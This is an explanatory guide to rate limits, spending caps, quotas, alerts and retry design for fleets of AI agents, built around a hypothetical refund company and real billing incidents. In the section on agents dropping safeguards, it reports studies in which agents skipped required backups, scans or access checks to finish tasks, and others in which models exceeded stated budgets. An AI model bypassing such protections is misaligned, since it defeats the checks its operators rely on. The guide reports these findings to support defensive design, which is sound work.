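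Anthropic's *Rate limits* lists monthly caps of $500, $1,000 and $200,000 for its three standard tiers, and no cap for customers with custom terms. A customer can set a lower limit for the whole organisation or for one workspace, a subdivision with its own keys. A limit on the default workspace may not cover some usage, including sessions of Anthropic's managed agents, but the organisation's limit covers all of it.

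Anthropic also has ramp limits, which cap how fast usage can grow. In any minute, a customer's usage can go only one step above its recent peak. Suppose the recent peak is 20,000 tokens a minute, the step is 10,000 and the ordinary rate limit is 500,000. Someone with a stolen key would need at least 48 minutes to reach the rate limit. That gives people time to respond, as the shared bucket does for refunds, but it doesn't limit total usage.

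The Claude apps gateway is a program that companies can use to route their developers' requests to Claude. Anthropic's *Claude apps gateway spend limits* explains that a cap for a group or organisation applies to each member separately, so a cap of $100 a day for 200 developers allows $20,000 a day in total. Warnings are sent at fixed percentages of the cap. An agent that spends $60 an hour under a $100 cap reaches it 25 minutes after the first warning and five minutes after the second. If the gateway can't reach its database of past spending within two seconds, it lets the request through by default, but the company can set it to refuse the request.

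All these thresholds count only spending on models, so they would do little for the refund company, where the model calls behind a $100 refund may cost only a few cents. Monthly limits are also a weak defence against a sudden fault. If a company normally spends $300 a day and sets a monthly limit of $9,000, a fault on the first of the month can use up the whole amount in one night.

### A stolen key and a $1.6 million weekend

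In February 2026, someone used a stolen API key to run up an $82,314 bill for Gemini, Google's family of AI models. The key belonged to a company of three developers in Mexico that normally spent about $180 a month. The Register reported the case in March, and Techzine's *Misused Gemini API key results in sky-high AI costs for startup* summarises that report. The figures come from a Reddit post by one of the developers.

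Over the 48 hours, the thief spent an average of $1,715 an hour. At that rate, an alert set at $360, twice the usual monthly bill, could have gone out within 13 minutes. But if the developers had been asleep for the next eight hours, they would still have lost about $13,700. A hard limit of $500 would have kept the loss close to $500 even while they slept.

Maruccia reports in *A stolen Gemini API key turned a $180 bill into $82,000* that Google pointed to customers' responsibility for their own keys and that the developers had received no reduction in their bill. One developer argued that providers should automatically halt or verify charges when usage becomes abnormal. Even a loose automatic limit of ten times the company's normal monthly spending would have stopped the charges at $1,800.

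Alerts can also arrive too late to help. *Unexpected €54k billing spike in 13 hours*, a post by zanbezi on Google's developer forum, describes charges that averaged over €4,000 an hour. The team had set one alert at €80 and another for unusual costs, but both came a few hours late. By then the bill could have passed €10,000. Google refused to adjust the charges. According to a reply in the thread, Gemini customers now have billing caps.

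Other thefts have been larger. *LLMjacking* (David, 2026) cites a report by Google's threat researchers that some victims lost more than $100,000 in a day, and that some lost $1 million before anyone cut off access. *Hackers ran up a $600,000 AI bill after swiping API keys* (Woollacott, 2026) reports that thieves used $600,000 of credits at METR, the research organisation that investigated the Hugging Face incident, with a key stolen in March, and that nobody noticed for weeks. METR wasn't paying for the tokens, so there was no growing bill to alert it to the theft.

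A second widely repeated case involves no thief, but it may never have happened. An article in SD Times describes an agent that hits a timeout on a Friday evening and starts retrying a contract review that costs $1.58 per document. By Monday morning it has processed 1,000 contracts 1,000 times each, at a total cost of about $1.6 million. The article names no company and shows no bill. apidays' *Community Spotlight*, an industry newsletter, attributes the story to Derric Gilling and calls it an example. Fuze's *The $1.6M Weekend* (2026), a page by a software vendor, reaches the same total from 4,847 calls at $330 each. There is good reason to treat the story as an illustration, since the two versions reach the same total from such different figures.

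A thousand retries per contract between 6 p.m. on Friday and 8 a.m. on Monday is only one every 3.7 minutes, so a rate limit on each contract might never be triggered. Total spending would grow by about $25,000 an hour, which an alert on the rate of spending would catch quickly. SD Times recommends such alerts, along with detection of repeated requests and a hard cap for each session.

*An Expensive Little Snafu*, a developer's own account by artlu, describes a much smaller case. A program kept retrying a file that its model could never process. Every day for about a week, it used up the developer's daily credits in about half an hour, then switched to a service that charged for every request. This cost a couple of hundred dollars in total. The switch kept the program running, but it also removed the limit that would have stopped the loop.

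### Too many alerts, or nobody to read them

People stop reading alerts that rarely require them to do anything. If the refund company sent an alert at 50% of its quota, it would send one every ordinary day, because its usual 800 refunds are 67% of the 1,200 allowed. In Fastly's example, every administrator receives an email whenever an engineer reaches $300. If 50 of 200 engineers reached $300 in the last week of a month, each administrator would get 50 emails about ordinary work and could easily miss one about a runaway agent. The drift detector's false alarms also take up the attention of the people who read these alerts.

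OpenAI advises customers to define a response for each threshold. At the refund company, the supervisor on duty might respond to an alert on the one-hour pair by checking which agents issued the most refunds and halting any that are repeating themselves. If nobody can name a response, the figure belongs in a weekly report. The company can test its thresholds on the last 50 working days of data before switching them on. A rule that would have sent 30 alerts on days when nothing was wrong needs a higher threshold.

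At night and on weekends, the response time may be far longer than 30 minutes. Fortune (2026) reports that the chief executive of the software company Maxio spent about $1,000 in one weekend through an agent he had left working. At the refund company, nobody may look at an alert between six on Friday evening and eight on Monday morning. If every agent goes wrong just after the employees leave, the fleet can use the last 400 refunds of Friday's quota and all 1,200 on each of the next three days, for a total loss of 4,000 refunds, or $120,000.

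A lower quota for unattended hours reduces this loss. Some legitimate runs continue after employees go home, so the company would base the quota on its record of those runs. If it allowed 50 refunds in total over the weekend, it could lose at most $1,500 at the average refund size.

It could also have the software stop the agents when nobody answers an alert. Suppose the night-time alert goes out at 20 refunds in an hour, and the software stops the agents if nobody confirms within 15 minutes that the activity is legitimate. The shared bucket allows at most 100 + 75 = 175 more refunds in that time, so a sudden fault would be stopped before it reached 200 refunds. If an employee slept through a false alarm, her overnight run would be unfinished in the morning.

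## What happens to the work when a limit is reached?

A task that stops halfway can leave the company worse off than one that never started. Suppose each support agent is limited to 100 tool calls a day across all tools. To settle a complaint, the agent looks up the order, pays the refund, emails the customer and writes a log entry. If the refund is the agent's 100th call that day, the customer gets the money, but the limiter blocks the email and the log entry.

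The next morning the customer, who has heard nothing, complains again. Another employee's agent finds no refund in the log and pays a second $30. A drift detector that counts refunds from the log also misses the first payment. If the limit is equally likely to fall after any of the four calls, half the agents that reach it will have paid a refund without logging it. If all 200 agents reached their limits on the day the courier lost its parcels, about 100 refunds would be missing from the log.

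### Reserving enough for the whole task

The company can prevent this by reserving the payment, the email and the log entry together. If any of the three is unavailable, the agent doesn't start. Writing a pending log entry before the payment also helps if the software crashes in between, because whoever finds the entry can ask the bank whether the money went out.

It is harder to reserve enough for a longer task, such as settling every complaint about a faulty kettle, and the agent's own estimate is a poor guide. In *BAGEN*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) recorded runs by five leading models in four test environments, then replayed each run turn by turn and asked the same model how much more it would need to finish, or whether success had become impossible. In all 20 combinations of model and environment, the model underestimated what it still needed more often than it overestimated it.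 The models usually recognised failure only in the last fifth of a failed run. Stopping a run as soon as the model called success impossible still saved 28% to 64% of the tokens used in failed runs, but it lowered the success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points.

The company can get a better figure from past runs. Suppose kettle-type tasks need 12 refunds on average, and 95% of them need 20 or fewer. If the company reserves 20 for each task, a quota of 1,200 can cover only 60 tasks at once. The software should return unused refunds to the quota. If a task needs more than 20, the software should stop it between complaints rather than partway through one.

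### Telling agents how much is left

An agent that knows its allowance is nearly gone could finish the current complaint without starting another. *Thinking Before Thinking* (2026) describes a system that notifies the agent each time it uses another 10% of its budget, and tells it to finish at 90%.

Experiments show that such information can change how agents work, though not always by making them more careful. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling*, gave web-research agents a budget of 100 searches and 100 page visits per question. After each tool result, a tracker showed the agent how much of each it had used and how much remained. Accuracy rose in all nine combinations of three models and three sets of questions, by 1.0 to 2.6 percentage points. The researchers also tried smaller budgets with Gemini 2.5 Pro:

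| Budget for each tool | Tracker | Accuracy | Searches | Page visits | Cost per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | No | 10.3% | 7.87 | 0.60 | 5.2 cents |
| 10 | Yes | 12.8% | 8.48 | 1.09 | 6.8 cents |
| 100 | No | 12.6% | 14.24 | 1.36 | 9.9 cents |

With the tracker and a budget of 10, the agent did as well as it had with a budget of 100 and no tracker. But when the budget was 10 in both cases, the agent used more of it with the tracker than without. That is welcome in research, but a company doesn't want an agent handling refunds to treat 8 remaining refunds as 8 to use up. The tracker's messages also urged the agent to make the best use of its resources, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the numbers from that of the encouragement.

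In other tests, models responded less strongly or less usefully to a stated budget. *EcoAgent-Bench* (2026) gave GPT-5.4 115 questions that required an expensive research tool. It used the tool on none of them with a tight budget and on only 3 with a loose one. Gemini made the opposite mistake. On 72 questions that cheap sources could answer, a loose budget raised its use of the expensive tool from 1.4% to 19.4%. Given a budget of 90 units on those questions, Gemini spent 116 on average and Claude Sonnet 122, so a stated budget can't replace an enforced limit.

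When several problems share one budget, early work can also use up what later work needs. *R^3-Bench* (2026) found that under a tight shared budget, most models missed solvable problems mainly because they had used the budget on other problems. A support agent that can issue only 12 refunds but has 15 complaints might likewise use up its refunds on the early ones, so the company may want it to list all the complaints before refunding any.

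Training can make agents more responsive to limits. In *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* (2026), agents trained to stay within a budget made about 1.9 calls per step when they had 10 steps and 1.5 to 1.6 when they had 32, so they adapted to the tighter limit partly by making more calls per step. A limit on steps would therefore restrict refunds less than the company expected, so the limit should count refunds instead.

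### When agents drop a safeguard to finish the job

An agent that can't complete one step may look for another way to reach its goal, and the new route may skip a safeguard. *The Detour Is the Danger* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on tasks with a required protection, such as backing up a file before changing it, scanning a document before uploading it, or checking access before a database query. Of the 756 runs, some had a failure in the protective service, some had random faults and some had no faults. The study covered service failures in general, and a rate limit is one possible cause of them.

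After a fault, agents went ahead without the protection in 41 of 249 runs (16.5%) when the protective service failed, and in 9 of 247 runs (3.6%) with random faults. The gap is partly because agents met the random faults less often. In 39 of these 50 runs, the agent still finished its task, so a company that checked only for finished work would have missed the problem. Similarly, if a limit blocked the refund company's tool for matching refunds to orders, an agent might pay a refund without the match.

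Agents also failed to keep the protection in 84 of 251 runs without faults. The models differed widely. DeepSeek Flash kept the protection in all 36 of its runs with a failing protective service, while GPT-4.1 mini skipped it from the start in 25 of 36.

Telling agents clearly that the protection had failed made little difference. In a second experiment, agents dropped the protection in 43 of 143 runs after an explicit failure message, 44 of 143 after a message that the step was incomplete, and 48 of 142 after a message that its status was unknown.

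Enforcement outside the agent worked much better. Ma and colleagues built a gate that checks, just before each sensitive action, whether the required protection is in place, whichever tool the agent has chosen. For an upload, the gate checks for a successful scan of that exact version of the file. In further runs with four models, 97 violations occurred in the 288 runs without the gate and none in the 576 runs with it. The researchers point out that a gate should produce this result if it covers every route.

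The gate also stopped legitimate work. When the protective service failed, GPT-4o mini finished only 9 of 35 tasks if the gate just blocked it, but 21 of 33 if the block came with an explanation of which conditions were missing and how to meet them safely. With the same explanation, DeepSeek Flash rose from 28 of 36 to 35 of 35.

The refund company can make such failures rarer by giving its scanning, backup and logging tools their own allowances. Fernandez's mixed counter let harmless reads block a transfer, and under a single limit of 100 calls, reads can block the log in the same way. A fleet that may issue 1,200 refunds needs at least 1,200 log entries and 1,200 order checks, so the company might allow 1,500 of each to leave room for retries. The experiments support separate allowances only indirectly, because they tested what happens when a protective service fails, not how to keep it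 available. The allowances still need a maximum, since a looping agent can fill a log too. If an allowance runs out, the refund tool should block payments until someone has investigated.

### What an error message should tell the agent

An agent may give up after a refusal when it only needed to wait. In *MCP Error Messages Written for Developers Hurt the Most Capable Agents Most*, Xu and Wu (2026) tested five OpenAI models on 24 tasks in which a rate limit blocked one call, running each task three times for every combination of model and error message.

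| Message to the agent | Tasks recovered |
|---|---|
| "Operation failed." | 59% |
| The cause alone | 5% |
| The cause and "Wait before retrying." | 6% |
| The cause and an instruction to wait a few seconds and repeat a named call | 88% |

The agents had no clock, and most ended their turn when the message told them only to wait. Xu and Wu also examined the error messages of 150 widely used servers that connect agents to tools. Of the 30 rate-limit messages that suggested a next step, 20 advised waiting and retrying, and none named the call to repeat.

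In the experiment, a repeated call succeeded immediately, so the 88% shows that agents will repeat a call when a message names it, but not that they can wait. A support agent with an empty token bucket may have to wait ten minutes, so the program that runs the agent should hold the call and send it when a token arrives.

A daily quota needs a different message. The refund tool could return a message that no payment was made, that the quota is used up until midnight, and that the agent should pass the complaint to the employee. None of the messages in the test included the time when the limit would lift, so it is still a guess, though a reasonable one, that including it would help.

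Open models also tend not to retry. Woo, Conde and Reviriego (2026), in *Same Error, Different Recovery*, found that after a temporary error, five of six models repeated the call in at most 37% of cases. The researchers then added a note after the failed call that described the failure and recommended a next action. On one benchmark this raised success after visible errors by 14.2 percentage points for small models and 10.5 for larger ones, but on another it made no measurable difference. Their system treats a rate limit as a temporary failure and sends the model a note that the same call should succeed if repeated. This advice suits a token bucket, but not a daily quota that won't reset for hours.

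An agent can safely repeat a payment that the limiter refused, but after a timeout it must send the same idempotency key as before. *RetryBench* (Liu, Liu and Lu, 2026) found that small changes in wording can affect whether it does. GPT-5.6 Luna reused the valid key in 39 of 40 decisions when a second, unnecessary key was labelled "Alternative key string", but in only 10 of 40 when it was labelled "Candidate recovery key". GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra reused the valid key every time. The refund tool should attach the key itself, so that the outcome doesn't depend on the model.

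### Retries that arrive together

Suppose the payment service can handle ten requests a second and refuses most of a burst from 200 agents. If every refused agent waits exactly 60 seconds, they all return in the same second and the service refuses most of them again. If each waits a random time of up to 60 seconds, about three requests arrive per second and the service can handle them all.

The Amazon Builders' Library article *Timeouts, retries, and backoff with jitter* recommends combining this random element, called jitter, with exponential backoff, in which the wait grows after each failure up to a maximum. It also recommends limiting the number of retries, for example with a token bucket, and retrying at only one layer of a system. If a request passes through five layers and each makes three attempts, a failing database at the bottom can receive 3⁵ = 243 times its normal load.

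In *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard* (2026), AI agents negotiated with each other in 950 games. After a rate-limit error, an agent could retry up to ten times, with waits that started at two seconds and could grow to two minutes. Only 20 decisions still failed after the last retry, all from one model under a sustained rate limit. If the waits double each time, ten retries take about ten minutes. That is long enough for a support agent's bucket to gain one token, but not for a daily quota to reset.

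Retries also slowed recovery from a large Google Cloud outage on June 12, 2025, which began in the system that checks quotas. According to Google's report, reproduced in Ventrata's *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025), a policy update with blank fields spread worldwide within seconds and made the checking program crash repeatedly. Engineers found the cause within ten minutes and disabled the faulty part within 40. But in one large region, so many copies of the program restarted together that they overloaded the database they relied on. The program had no randomised backoff, and full recovery there took up to 2 hours and 40 minutes.

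Google decided to let requests through in future when such a check fails. That keeps services running but removes the limit for as long as the fault lasts. The refund company could allow reads during a fault and refuse refunds until the check works again. In *Quick takes on the GCP public incident write-up* (Hochstein, 2025), the software engineer Lorin Hochstein recalls his conjecture that most major incidents in very reliable systems involve either an attempt to fix a small problem or a component meant to improve reliability. He couldn't tell whether the quota system fitted the second description, because Google's report didn't explain what the new checks were for.

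### Fair shares and exceptions

When 200 agents share a quota, one agent can use it all up and stop the work of the other 199. An agent with no limit of its own that issues a refund every ten seconds uses up a quota of 1,200 refunds in 3 hours and 20 minutes. Someone could also use up the quota on purpose to stop the company from paying its customers. A limit of 12 refunds per agent makes this much harder, because using up the quota would then take 100 agents.

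Guaranteed shares protect the other agents further. Suppose an attacker controls 80 agents and acts before the working day begins. At 12 refunds each, they take 960 and leave 240 for the other 120 agents, which normally issue 480. If the company instead guarantees every agent 4 refunds and puts the remaining 400 in a common pool, the attacker can take at most 320 + 400 = 720, and the other 120 agents keep their 480.

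Some honest employees would still run out of refunds, because someone with six complaints couldn't use the spare refunds of a colleague with two. If each employee's daily complaints follow a Poisson distribution, about 94 of the 480 refunds would have to wait. On an ordinary day the pool easily covers these differences, since the whole fleet draws only about 156 refunds from it.

Dividing a quota fairly doesn't help when everyone has a good reason to exceed it. On the day the courier loses its parcels, employees need to issue 4,000 refunds, but the quota allows 1,200. Ordinary work leaves 400 of the daily refunds unused, so the last of the remaining 2,800 customers would wait a week.

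A supervisor could grant an exception for 2,800 more refunds that day, limited to orders on the courier's list of lost parcels and to one refund per order. An attacker could not use the exception to pay other accounts. The extra refunds would cost $84,000 at the average size, and the $100 cap would limit the added exposure to $280,000.

The company should record who approved each exception, the reason, the amount and the expiry time, and have a second person review the exception afterwards. The records show when exceptions have become routine. If supervisors release 400 extra refunds every Monday, the real Monday quota is 1,600, and the company should use that figure to calculate its exposure.
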